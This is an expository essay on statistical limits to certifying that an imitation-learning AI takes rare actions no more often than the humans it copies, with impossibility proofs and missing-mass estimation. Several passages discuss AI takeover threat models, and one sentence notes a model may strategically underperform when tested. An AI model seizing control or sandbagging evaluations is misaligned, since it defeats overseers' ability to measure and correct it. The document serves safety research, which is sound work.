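# Statistical limits on certifying that an imitator stays close to a human policy on rare actions

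## What it would mean to certify an imitator on rare actions

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. Examples include a driving program that learns from the steering of human drivers and a language model that learns only to predict what people write next. The method interests AI safety researchers because a good imitator would be unlikely to do things that people have never done. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept human extinction. A system that took such control and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one. Paul Christiano makes a related point in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, which discusses a "copycat" AI that predicts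 what its user would do and then does it. Such a system "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes without anyone having to describe them.

Both arguments are about good copies, but real imitators are approximate, and Christiano concludes that an approximate copycat has no such guarantee. That leaves the statistical question of whether anyone could use a finite record of human behaviour to check that an approximate copy is close enough on the actions that matter, most of which are rare.

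### The basic terms

The *human policy* gives the probability that the demonstrating human, or group of humans, takes each action in each situation. In a given situation, h(a) is the human policy's probability of action a. The *imitator* is a model trained on human actions, and m(a) is its probability of action a in the same situation. The *demonstrations* are the N recorded human actions or episodes, treated as independent samples from the human policy.

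An *event* is any set of actions, or of whole histories of actions and observations. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an action that will probably send an email to the White House. Many different keystroke sequences belong to that event, and its probability is the sum of theirs. A *tail event* is one with probability about 1/N or less under the human policy, so N demonstrations contain it about once or not at all.

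The *probability ratio* of an event E is m(E)/h(E), the imitator's probability of E divided by the human's. Suppose an office clerk with access to a company's archive deletes all of it once in a million actions, and the clerk's imitator does so once in a thousand. The ratio is 1,000, even though the two might be indistinguishable in everything else they do. Someone who watched ten thousand actions by each would probably see no deletions by the clerk and about ten by the imitator.

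A *ratio bound* is the claim that, for some constant C,

m(E) ≤ C · h(E) for every event E.

The clerk's imitator violates the bound for every C below 1,000. The bound also requires that the imitator never do anything the human never does. It limits how much more often the imitator does something than the human, but not how much less often. The logarithm of the smallest C that works is called the Rényi divergence of order infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the largest ratio over all events equals the largest ratio over single outcomes. When there are finitely many actions, this is true because the ratio for a set of actions is a weighted average of the ratios for its members, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Checking every single action is therefore enough, although there may be astronomically many.

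A *certificate* is a procedure that takes the demonstrations and the imitator as input and outputs either a claim that a ratio bound holds or no claim. The probability that it outputs a false claim, over the random draw of the demonstrations, must be at most δ, say 5%. A procedure that never outputs a claim meets this requirement, so a useful certificate must also output one reasonably often when the imitator is close. A certificate is *distribution-free* if its error guarantee holds for every possible human policy.

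### Why the bound covers every event

If the designers could name the catastrophic action in advance, they could measure how often the imitator takes it, or block it, and would hardly need a human for comparison. The difficulty is listing every such action. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a system whose only goal is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it accidentally causes a crash. Whoever wrote that goal left out the crash, and designers could leave a catastrophe off a list of forbidden actions in the same way.

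Taylor's quantilizer satisfies a ratio bound by design. It ranks the actions people take by a stated goal and imitates only those in the top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that it takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators, so imitating the top 1% gives C = 100. If actions also cause some hidden harm that the goal omits, and the demonstrators cause at most k of it on average, then the quantilizer causes at most k/q on average, however that harm is distributed across actions. By contrast, if a strategy gives any probability to an action the demonstrators never take, its average harm could be arbitrarily large, because their behaviour places no limit on the harm from that action.

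The same reasoning works for any imitator. If the ratio exceeds C on some event, then a hidden cost of 1 on that event and 0 elsewhere makes the imitator's average cost more than C times the human's. So bounding the ratio by C is both necessary and sufficient to keep every unnamed harm to at most C times the human level.

An imitator can satisfy the bound and still be bad at its task. Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot learning from this person can stack blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but can fail in a nearly human way. If the robot always fails, it fails 20 times as often as the person (100% against 5%) and satisfies the bound with C = 20. The person never stacks the blocks slowly and successfully, so no C is large enough for a robot that does.

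### From the human's rate to the imitator's

If the ratio bound holds and the human's probability of catastrophe is p, the imitator's is at most Cp. This follows from summing the inequality m(a) ≤ C · h(a) over all catastrophic actions. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses the same step to bound the risk of copying. It compares a generative model with a "safe" model trained without access to a given copyrighted work. If the log ratio of their probabilities never exceeds k bits, the generative model's chance of producing something substantially similar to the work is at most 2^k times the safe model's chance, or about a thousand times for k = 10.

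The inference also requires p to be small. If C = 1,000 and p is one in a billion, the imitator's probability is at most one in a million. With the same C and p at 1%, the limit is 10, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. Vyas and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a prompt contains the protected text and asks the model to print it. Even the safe model will print it, so the bound holds without preventing the copying. They consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) is more critical of the definition and proves that a model can satisfy it and still enable verbatim copying.

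For an imitator of people, the corresponding worry is that p depends on the situation. Nobody has seized total control of humanity, but this may be due more to lack of opportunity than to lack of will. A system with powers that no person has held would face situations for which there is no human record from which to estimate p. Cohen and Hutter partly address this by claiming that few people would accept extinction even if they had total control. The claim is plausible, but it is a judgement about human character, and nobody has measured the frequency.

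Small risks also add up over many actions. An imitator that takes a billion actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, would cause a thousand disasters on average. The ratio of the imitator's probability to the human's can also compound over time. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of the actions and of the environment's responses, and the response terms cancel in the ratio. A ratio of at most 1.1 at every step therefore allows a ratio of nearly 14,000 over 100 steps. For long tasks, the useful bound is one on whole episodes, and N then counts episodes instead of single actions.

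### Ratios and average distances

Machine learning more often measures closeness by an average. *KL divergence* is the average log probability ratio between two distributions, taken under the one named first:

KL(human‖imitator) = Σ h(a) · log[h(a)/m(a)]

KL(imitator‖human) = Σ m(a) · log[m(a)/h(a)]

*Total variation distance* is the largest gap, |m(E) − h(E)|, over all events E. An action with a tiny probability under both policies adds almost nothing to any of these quantities, because total variation counts only the difference between the two probabilities and KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of their ratio by a tiny probability. So an imitator can look almost perfect on average while taking one rare action a thousand times as often as the human does.

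The two directions of KL divergence can differ without limit. In an example from Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, the imitator has a small probability, say one in a thousand, of taking an action that the trusted policy never takes. KL(human‖imitator) is then about 0.001, while KL(imitator‖human) is infinite. Ordinary imitation aims to minimize KL(human‖imitator). Total variation is an even weaker safeguard, because a limit of 0.01 allows a system to put 1% of its probability on a single action that no human would take.

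A ratio bound with constant C implies that KL(imitator‖human) is at most log C. This follows from van Erven and Harremoës's proof that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises from 1, where it equals KL divergence, to infinity. The bound does not limit KL(human‖imitator), which is infinite for the robot that always fails, because that robot never does what the person does 95% of the time. A small KL(imitator‖human) also does not imply a ratio bound with a modest C. Vyas and colleagues can derive a limit on the probability of events from KL divergence only by assuming that the log ratio stays close to its average except with some probability δ′, which they must then add to the limit. If δ′ is one in a thousand, the limit is too loose to help with a one-in-a-million event.

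The case for measuring *relative error*, meaning error as a fraction of the true value, depends on which mistakes do harm. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) compare an event whose probability rises from 1% to 2% with one whose probability rises from one in a billion to 1%. Both rise by about one percentage point, but the first probability doubles while the second grows ten-million-fold. They argue that the second increase should cause far more concern, since people tend to keep truly devastating events well below 1%. There is less reason to bound this ratio if rare human actions are mostly harmless, but relaxing the bound only for the harmless ones would require a list of the harmful ones.

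### One side computed, the other sampled

Anyone who holds the imitator can compute m(a) for any action, even one that nobody has ever taken. A language model gives a probability for each successive piece of a text, and the product of these is the probability of the whole. No such calculation exists for a person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate their method with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for fussy clients by intuition and could not write down the probabilities behind the choices. An observer can only record what the agent picks. Carey notes the same gap between theory and practice for quantilizers, where the guarantee refers to the human distribution but the experiments had only samples from it. Copyright is an easier case in this respect, since the safe model is a program whose probabilities a computer can evaluate.

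Because of this asymmetry, a certificate must prove a *lower* bound on the human's probability. The condition m(a) ≤ C · h(a) is the same as h(a) ≥ m(a)/C, and m(a) and C are known. Suppose the clerk's imitator matched the clerk perfectly and deleted the archive once in a million actions. To certify it with C = 10, one would have to show that the clerk deletes the archive at least once in ten million actions. Ten thousand demonstrations would very probably contain no deletions, so they would not distinguish this clerk from one who never deletes anything.

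The safety argument thus requires the same data to show both that people almost never take the catastrophic action, so that p is small, and that they take it often enough to account for the probability the imitator gives it. A long record without the action helps show that p is small but does not help establish a lower bound on p. The only exceptions are actions to which the imitator gives probability zero, for which the bound holds automatically.

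### Learning, estimating and certifying

*Learning* a good imitator means producing a model that is close to the human policy. A model might match the clerk exactly, even on one-in-a-million deletions, without anyone being able to tell from the demonstrations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a learning result of this general kind. They show that events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under their cautious imitator, which sometimes asks the human to act. Their proof assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true human policy is one of the candidates the learner considers.

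*Estimating* means producing a number for how far apart the two policies are. *On the Complexity of Estimating Renyi Divergences* (Skorski, 2017) shows that even when one distribution is known exactly and only the other must be sampled, events that are unlikely under the known distribution can make the number of samples required arbitrarily large, whatever the estimation method. This result does not settle the certification problem, because Skorski's ratios have the sampled distribution in the numerator, whereas a ratio bound has the sampled human policy in the denominator.

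An estimate may err in either direction and still be useful, but a certification procedure may approve a bad imitator with probability at most δ. If a training method were proven, for every human policy, to produce an imitator that satisfies the ratio bound with probability at least 1 − δ, then running the method and always approving its output would itself be a distribution-free certificate. Where the record contains some actions many times, a crude method can come close to this by imitating only those actions and giving every other action zero probability, but it then discards everything rare that people do, good or bad.

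Language models ordinarily give some probability to actions absent from the record. Certifying an imitator that does this requires a *structural assumption*, which is a restriction, made before seeing the data, on which human policies are possible. Such an assumption can supply the missing lower bound on the human probability of an unseen action, for example by relating that probability to the probabilities of common actions. The certificate may not hold if the assumption is false.

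## One action that never appears in the demonstrations

Suppose an auditor is worried about one action a, such as deleting the archive. The clerk does this with unknown probability p. None of the N demonstrations contains a deletion, but the imitator deletes the archive with probability m(a) > 0. To certify the imitator with constant C, the auditor must show that p is at least m(a)/C.

### How often a rare action goes unseen

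If an action appears in a demonstration with probability p, a record of N independent demonstrations lacks it with probability (1 − p)^N. When p = 1/N, the action appears in one demonstration per record on average, but a record still lacks it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 1/4 for N = 2 and rises toward 1/e, or about 0.37, as N grows. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, call the general statement the "outlier risk lemma": if a property has probability at most 1/N, then N ≥ 2 independent samples all lack it with probability at least 1/4. The property can cover a whole set of actions, such as every way of emailing the White House. An action with p = 1/(100N) is missing from about 99% of records.

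*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment that ran into this problem. The experimenters studied how an AI model behaved when its tools failed at random, at various rates. The three lowest rates ran from one failure in 1,000 trials down to one in 10,000, and each batch had at most 50 trials. All 90 batches at these rates had no failures. The formula predicts about 88 empty batches, so sample size alone accounts for the result, but on a graph it looked the same as a real disappearance of the effect. The experimenters could work this out because they had set the failure rates themselves. The auditor can't do the same, because nobody sets the clerk's rate and the auditor has only the record.

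### An upper limit but no lower limit

The 95% upper limit on p is the largest value that gives a record without the action at least a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications, because zero complications among n patients are compatible with a risk as high as 3/n. The paper gives the rule for n above 30.

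The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate. The rule of three gives 300.

The lower limit is the smallest p compatible with the record. A clerk who never deletes anything always produces a record with no deletions, so the lower limit is zero however large N is. Raising it would require something beyond the data, such as a prior belief about how people behave.

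Surgeons don't need a lower limit on the complication rate, since they want it to be low, but a lower limit matters when the unknown rate is in the denominator of the quantity of interest. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 cases. The false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 3/13,000, so the share of positive results that are correct could be anywhere from 100% down to 1.7%.

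Demonstrations that never include an action can't put an upper limit on the ratio of the imitator's probability of taking it to the human's. Suppose an imitator of a human clerk deletes an archive once in a thousand actions, and an auditor has 10,000 demonstrations from the clerk without a deletion. The clerk's deletion rate is at most 3/10,000 with 95% confidence, so the ratio is at least 3.3, but it could also be 1,000 or infinite. The auditor can conclude that this imitator deletes too often. However, if an imitator sometimes deletes, no number of demonstrations without a deletion can show that its rate is acceptably close to the clerk's.

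Kaur measures the weight of a test result by comparing its probability under two hypotheses. In a safety test, a clean result slightly favours the safer hypothesis. For example, 520 harmless answers are 0.77 times as probable at a harm rate of one in 1,000 as at one in 2,000. With demonstrations, a record with no deletions counts against the imitator, because it favours the hypothesis that the clerk never deletes, and in that case no ratio bound holds. When the number of demonstrations N is large, such a record is about 0.37 times as probable from a clerk who deletes with probability 1/N as from a clerk who never deletes. If the clerk deletes with probability 1/(100N) instead, the ratio is 0.99, so the record is almost no evidence either way.

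### Two humans with the same record

A short proof shows that no procedure can extract a lower bound, even one more sophisticated than a confidence limit. The proof uses Le Cam's two-point method, a standard tool for proving that a statistical task is impossible. As *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) explains, the method involves finding two well-separated possibilities that produce nearly indistinguishable data. Any procedure that worked for both would have to tell them apart.

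Suppose Ann takes action a with probability p. Ben never takes it but otherwise acts like Ann, so his probability for every other action is hers divided by 1 − p. The imitator takes action a with some probability above zero, and it may be a perfect copy of Ann.

If the demonstrations come from Ben, no ratio bound holds, because the imitator sometimes takes an action that Ben never takes. A certificate with error at most δ therefore accepts the imitator with probability at most δ.

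If they come from Ann, the record lacks a with probability (1 − p)^N. Records of Ann that lack a have exactly the same distribution as records of Ben, so the certificate accepts these with probability at most δ too. Even if it accepts every record that does contain a, its total probability of accepting is at most

(1 − p)^N · δ + 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For δ = 0.05 and large N, this gives the following ceilings:

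| Ann's probability of the action | Chance that the record lacks it | Ceiling on the chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 3/N | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1/N | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 1/(10N) | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 1/(100N) | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The limit sets in gradually around 1/N. At 3/N, the proof imposes no restriction. At 1/(100N), even for a perfect imitator, a certificate can hardly do better than accepting at random 5% of the time without using the data.

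The constant C does not appear in the result, so allowing a ratio of a trillion instead of two would not help. Unlimited computing power or complete knowledge of the imitator would not help either. The argument also applies to an imitator that learned from the same demonstrations, since identical records lead to the same imitator whether Ann or Ben produced them.

The proof also works if Ben sometimes takes the action, which may be more realistic for a person, as long as his probability of doing so is below both p and m(a)/C. The ratio bound is then still false for him. Ann's behaviour is equivalent to tossing a biased coin before each action, taking a if it lands heads and otherwise acting as Ben would. The chance of heads is at most p, so all N coins land tails with probability at least (1 − p)^N. In that case every recorded action is drawn from Ben's policy, and the same ceiling follows.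 McAllester and Stratos use a similar coin-tossing mixture to prove that no distribution-free method can guarantee, from N samples, that a KL divergence exceeds ln N.

For large C, a simple rule nearly reaches the ceiling. Suppose m(a) = 1/N and C = 20, and let the certificate accept whenever a appears at least once. The bound for this action is false only if the human's probability is below 1/(20N). In that case a appears with probability below 5%, so the error is small enough. If Ann's probability is 1/N, the rule accepts about 63% of the time, close to the ceiling of 68%.

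An older impossibility result has a similar cause. The Bahadur–Savage theorem, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents, implies that no distribution-free method can give a finite confidence interval for the average of a quantity with no upper bound. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) explains why using the example of an outcome with probability τ and value v/τ. However small τ is, the outcome adds v to the average, and no amount of sampling can rule out such an outcome. Known bounds on the quantity make finite intervals possible. The equivalent for an imitator would be a known lower bound on the human's probability of each action, which is a structural assumption.

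### After one, three or ten sightings

Once the action has occurred in the record, the lower limit rises above zero. For large N and small p, the number of sightings approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean Np. The lower limit on Np is the value at which a record would have a 5% chance of containing at least as many sightings as the auditor found. For one sighting, solving 1 − e^(−Np) = 0.05 gives Np = 0.051. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference chapter for physicists, lists the limits for other counts, including 0.82 for three sightings and 5.4 for ten.

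After three sightings, an imitator that matches the observed frequency gives the action probability 3/N. The human's probability is at least 0.82/N, so the auditor can certify that the imitator's probability is at most 3/0.82, or about 3.7, times the human's. The table shows the results for one, three and ten sightings. Its last column gives the number of demonstrations needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion action that many times.

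| Sightings | Lower limit on Np | Ratio the auditor can certify | Demonstrations for a one-in-a-billion action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | about 20 | 3.0 billion |
| 3 | 0.82 | 3.7 | 6.3 billion |
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 15.7 billion |

The first few sightings lower the ratio most. By the same formula, going from ten sightings to a hundred lowers it only from 1.8 to about 1.2.

Recording 15.7 billion demonstrations at one action per second, day and night, would take about 500 years. A thousand clerks could produce them in six months at that rate, so for brief and common tasks the limit is expense. If each demonstration is an hour-long episode, the same number would take 1.8 million years of work. N includes only demonstrations relevant to the situation in question, whereas the trillions of words that language models learn from come from a huge variety of situations. Observing a disaster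 ten times would also require it to happen ten times, and nobody would survive human extinction to record it.

These limits hold for one action that the auditor chose before looking at the record. Suppose there are 1,000 rare actions, each with human probability 1/(100N). About ten of them will appear in the record by chance. An imitator that matches the observed frequencies will give each of those ten a probability of 1/N, which is a hundred times too high, even though the limit for a single sighting would seem to cap the ratio at 20. Keeping the total error at 5% across 1,000 actions may mean allowing only 0.005% for each, and then one sighting can only certify that the ratio is below about 20,000. The Particle Data Group warns physicists of a related mistake. If they look at their data before deciding whether to report an upper limit or a two-sided interval, their actual confidence can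 be lower than they state. It is easier to estimate the missing mass, the total human probability of all unseen actions, than to set a lower bound on each one.

### Cohen and Hutter's argument from unprecedented acts

In a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter treat the absence of certain acts from human history as a reason for confidence, because an imitator that seized total control would stand out from every human. Training an imitator means searching for something indistinguishable from humans, so they consider any prediction of extinction very surprising and ask anyone who makes one for a high degree of rigour.

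The act would be easy to recognize afterwards, but by then it would be too late, and being easy to recognize does not make it improbable. If an imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of starting to seize control at each action, there is a 99% chance that it will not do so in 10,000 actions. In that case, an observer could not tell it from an imitator that never would.

Developers could test the imitator in simulations. This is easier than measuring the human's rate, because the testers want an upper limit on how often the imitator misbehaves, and clean trials provide one. By the rule of three, about 3 million clean trials would put the rate below one in a million. Smaller tests provide little evidence about rates this low. Kaur calculates that 100,000 clean trials would not even double the odds that the harm rate had halved if the original rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur also warns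 that a model may strategically underperform when it detects a test.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Cohen and Hutter's paper on the grounds that nobody has yet had the opportunity to take total control. N is therefore zero for that situation, so even the rule of three gives no useful bound, and the data are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that a human would take control.

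Like Cohen and Hutter, the commenter was fairly confident that few people would accept extinction even then, but called this an extrapolation to conditions nobody has experienced directly. The commenter still thought imitators were probably safe, mainly because they seemed unlikely to gain such powers. The person who shared the paper replied that people acquire power gradually and, beyond some point, have less use for more, and that a good imitator would share this disposition. The commenter attributed the gradual pace to the limits of people's abilities, not to their desires. Because the disagreement is about human motives, observing people without such power for longer would do little to resolve it.

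Another commenter pointed out that some of the people an AI imitates, such as religious extremists and radical environmentalists, may want extinction or at least mass death. The reply was that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models, and that few people who call for extinction would cause it on their own. This objection concerns the human's probability of catastrophe, not the ratio that C bounds. If one demonstrator in a million would end humanity given the chance, a perfect imitator of the whole group would satisfy the bound with C = 1 but still have a one-in-a-million risk of doing so each time it had that chance.

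Two of Cohen and Hutter's rebuttals suggest how they might respond to the proof about Ann and Ben. One answers David Krueger's argument that an imitator could mistake human planning for perfectly optimal planning, which might involve taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit its whole dataset. A model that acts like a human in most contexts but plans optimally in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome", and they expect an advanced learner to prefer a simpler explanation. This is a good reason to expect that training will not add elaborate inhuman schemes to an otherwise human imitator. It is less helpful for estimating how often a person does something rare but ordinary. A clerk who never deletes the archive is about as simple to describe as one who deletes it once in a billion actions, so the auditor cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine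 which of them produced the record.

The other rebuttal concerns a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a language model comes to believe that it is the superintelligent AI in a story and acts out the plot. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors do not know how to take over the world, so they could describe the takeover only in outline, and a faithful imitator would do the same. If they are right, the imitator's probability of a successful takeover is tiny, and there is no need to compare it with a human's. The argument depends on the imitator having no more skill than the people it copies. It also applies only to catastrophes beyond human ability, so it does not cover deleting an archive, which a human can do.

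## All the unseen actions taken together

An auditor who cannot put a lower limit on the human's probability of one unseen action might be able to put one on the total probability of all unseen actions, called the *missing mass*. The thousand rare actions described above have probability 1/(100N) each, so their total probability is 10/N, which is high enough to measure. The missing mass is also the probability that the next demonstration will show a new action.

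Counting does not measure the missing mass directly. Unseen actions have a frequency of zero in every record, whatever their total probability.

### The Good–Turing estimate

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a better method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass is the share of demonstrations whose action occurs exactly once in the record. Suppose a clerk's 20 recorded actions are nine filings, five email replies, three print jobs, one password reset, one toner order and one shredded letter. Three of the 20 actions occur only once, so the estimate is 15%.

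We can see why this works by setting aside each demonstration in turn and checking whether the other 19 contain the same action. They do for the filings, replies and print jobs. They don't for the password reset, the toner order and the shredded letter, so three of the 20 demonstrations would have shown a new action.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, give the corresponding identity. An action with human probability h(a) occurs exactly once in N demonstrations with probability N · h(a) · (1 − h(a))^(N−1). Dividing by N and summing over all actions gives the average value of the estimate:

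Σ h(a) · (1 − h(a))^(N−1)

An action a is absent from N − 1 demonstrations with probability (1 − h(a))^(N−1), and when absent it adds h(a) to the missing mass. The average missing mass after N − 1 demonstrations is therefore the same sum. One more demonstration lowers this average by at most 1/N, so the estimate exceeds the missing mass after N demonstrations by at most 1/N on average.

If the thousand rare actions are the only ones the record is likely to lack, about 990 of them will be missing, with a total probability of 9.9/N. About ten will appear once, so the estimate will be about 10/N. This is close to the true total, even though the observed frequency of each of those ten actions is far too high.

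### Additive error and relative error

The Good–Turing estimate has a guarantee that holds for every human policy. Using earlier work by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that with probability at least 1 − γ the estimate differs from the missing mass by at most

1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, this is about 5 percentage points.

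This margin is good enough when people often do new things. If 2,000 of the 10,000 demonstrations show an action that appears in no other demonstration, the missing mass is between about 15% and 25%. The auditor can compute the imitator's total probability for the unseen actions by subtracting its probabilities for the seen actions from 1. If that total is 30%, the probability ratio for the unseen actions as a group is at most about 2 (30% divided by 15%).

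If only ten of the 10,000 demonstrations contain an action that appears only once in the data, the estimate is 0.1% and the margin is still 5 points. The missing mass could be anything from zero to about 5%, so the auditor has no lower limit above zero and cannot certify any ratio. More data may not help, because the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N while the missing mass can shrink as fast as 1/N. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models*, point out that an estimator that always returns zero also has an additive error that vanishes as N grows, because the missing mass itself vanishes.

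Bounding the ratio requires an estimate of the missing mass with small relative error, because the missing mass is in the denominator. If the true missing mass is one in a million, an estimate of one in a thousand is off by less than 0.1 percentage points but would make the estimated ratio a thousand times smaller than the true one.

### No estimator works for every human policy

Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator, Good–Turing or otherwise, can learn the missing mass in relative error for every human policy. Learning here means that, with enough demonstrations, the estimate divided by the true value is as close to 1 as desired, with probability as close to 1 as desired. This definition is lenient because the number of demonstrations needed may depend on the policy, so an auditor who does not know the policy would not know when to trust the estimate, even if an estimator met the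 definition.

Mossel and Ohannessian's proof starts from a geometric distribution, in which the probabilities of successive actions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They leave the first action alone and split each later probability (1/4, 1/8 and so on) between a pair of actions, giving a quarter of it to one and three quarters to the other. Either action in a pair can have the larger share, so each infinite sequence of choices defines a different policy. They call these policies *dithered* geometric distributions.

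Two clerks, Carol and Dan, have policies that agree on every action before the k-th pair, which has total probability T. Carol takes the pair's first action with probability T/4 and its second with probability 3T/4, while Dan does the reverse. All the later pairs together also have probability T, because T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + … = T.

The next step is a *coupling*, a way of drawing Carol's and Dan's actions jointly so that each clerk's actions, taken alone, still follow that clerk's policy. Each joint draw has one of these results:

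| Carol's action | Dan's action | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any action before pair k | The same action | 1 − 2T in total |
| First action of pair k | First action of pair k | T/4 |
| Second action of pair k | Second action of pair k | T/4 |
| Second action of pair k | First action of pair k | T/2 |
| Any action after pair k | Any action after pair k, drawn independently | T in total |

Now suppose that Carol's record contains every action up to and including the first action of pair k, and none of the later ones. The two clerks can differ only when Carol takes one of those later actions, so Dan's record is identical to hers.

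The same actions are also missing from both records, but their probabilities differ. Carol's missing mass is 3T/4 + T = 7T/4, and Dan's is T/4 + T = 5T/4, so hers is 7/5 of his. Any estimator must give the same answer for both because their records are identical. The best compromise is wrong by a sixth of the true value, or about 17%, in both cases.

Such a coincidence matters only if its probability stays above some fixed level as the record grows. Mossel and Ohannessian therefore use sample sizes of 6.5 · 2^k (13, 26, 52 and so on), so that the record doubles in length each time the pair becomes half as probable. The record then contains about three actions from pair k on average, however large k is. They calculate that the coincidence has a probability of at least 2 in 10,000 at each of these sample sizes.

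An estimator therefore cannot be accurate for both clerks with probability above 0.9999. If it were, it would sometimes be accurate for both when the coincidence occurs, which is impossible. So for each k, at least one way of ordering pair k makes the estimator fail, whatever the order of the later pairs. Choosing that order for the first pair, then the second, and so on for every pair produces a single policy for which the estimator fails at all of these sample sizes. It fails even if it is designed on the correct assumption that the policy is a dithered geometric distribution.

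The theorem uses one constant, ε = 10⁻⁴, for both the size of the error and its probability, so it guarantees only that the estimate is wrong by more than 0.01% with a probability of more than 0.01%. An auditor working with C = 10 could ignore that. Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to optimize the constants, and their argument gives errors of almost 17% with about the same probability. The result matters because the probability of failure does not fall to zero as N grows. But a gap of 7/5 is too small to rule out an estimator that is always right to within a factor of two.

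### Larger errors and other kinds of data

A later, simpler proof gives larger errors. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) chooses the human policy at random using a Dirichlet process. In the version it uses, one action receives a uniformly random share of the total probability, the next receives a random share of what remains, and so on. After N demonstrations, the distribution of the missing mass depends only on N, not on which actions were demonstrated, and its average is 1/(N + 1).

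From this, Ayed and colleagues derive a failure rate for every estimator. For any ε below 1/4, there is a policy for which the true value differs from the estimate by more than a fraction ε of the estimate, with probability at least 1 − 2ε/(1 − ε), at arbitrarily large sample sizes. For ε = 10%, that probability is 78%. Under the same distribution, even the best possible guess is wrong by more than a factor of two about half the time, and by more than a factor of ten about 5% of the time. The tiny constants in the earlier theorem therefore come from its method of proof, and the problem is much harder than they suggest.

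The same limit applies to pooling when actions differ by degree. Suppose the record lists the amounts of money a clerk has transferred, and the auditor wants the probability that the next transfer will be larger than all N so far. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can learn this probability in relative error for every continuous distribution. They see this as a reason to assume some regularity in the distribution, as is usual in extreme value theory, the statistics of records and rare extremes.

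Recording long episodes that each contain many kinds of action does not help either. Ayed and colleagues (2019) study observations that can each show several features, where every feature appears independently with its own unknown probability. The missing mass is then the expected number of new features in the next observation, and again no estimator learns it in relative error for every set of probabilities. These theorems rule out a single estimator that works for all policies, but estimators can succeed on some restricted families, including many with heavy tails.

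### What an auditor can certify by pooling

An auditor who chooses a class of actions before looking at the record can treat the class as a single action. Suppose the class is "deletes any file", and 30 of a clerk's 10,000 recorded actions belong to it. By the single-action method above, the clerk's probability of deleting a file is at least 0.22% with 95% confidence. If the imitator's total probability for the class is 0.3%, the auditor can certify that its ratio for the class is at most 1.4. This works for any class whose human probability is well above 1/N, even if every action in it is too rare to measure.

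The certificate covers only the class as a whole. Suppose the clerk deletes files 0.3% of the time, nearly always temporary ones, and deletes the company archive once in a million actions. The imitator also deletes files 0.3% of the time, but a tenth of its deletions are of the archive. The ratio of the imitator's probability to the clerk's is then 1 for the class and 300 for the archive. The record has a 99% chance of containing no archive deletion, in which case it can't be used to detect the difference.

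The archive accounts for one in 3,000 of the clerk's deletions, so a ratio of 300 for the archive adds only 0.1 to the class ratio, which is a weighted average. The class bound therefore gives no lower limit on the clerk's probability of deleting the archive.

Smaller classes would hide fewer differences between actions, but only a limited number can be useful, because at most N/10 non-overlapping classes can each have a human probability of 10/N or more. With 10,000 demonstrations, that is at most 1,000 classes to cover every possible action. Pooling is therefore most useful when the actions in a class are about equally harmful, because then it does not matter which ones the imitator prefers. But to choose such classes, the auditor must already know which actions are harmful, and a ratio bound was supposed to make that unnecessary.

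The guarantee fails if the auditor chooses the class after looking at the record. In the earlier example of a thousand rare actions, about ten appear in the record. An auditor who treats those ten as a class will count ten sightings and conclude that their total human probability is at least 5.4/N. The true total is 1/(10N), which is 54 times lower. An imitator that matches the observed frequencies gives this class a probability of 10/N. The true ratio of imitator probability to human probability is therefore 100, but the auditor would certify a ratio of 1.8.

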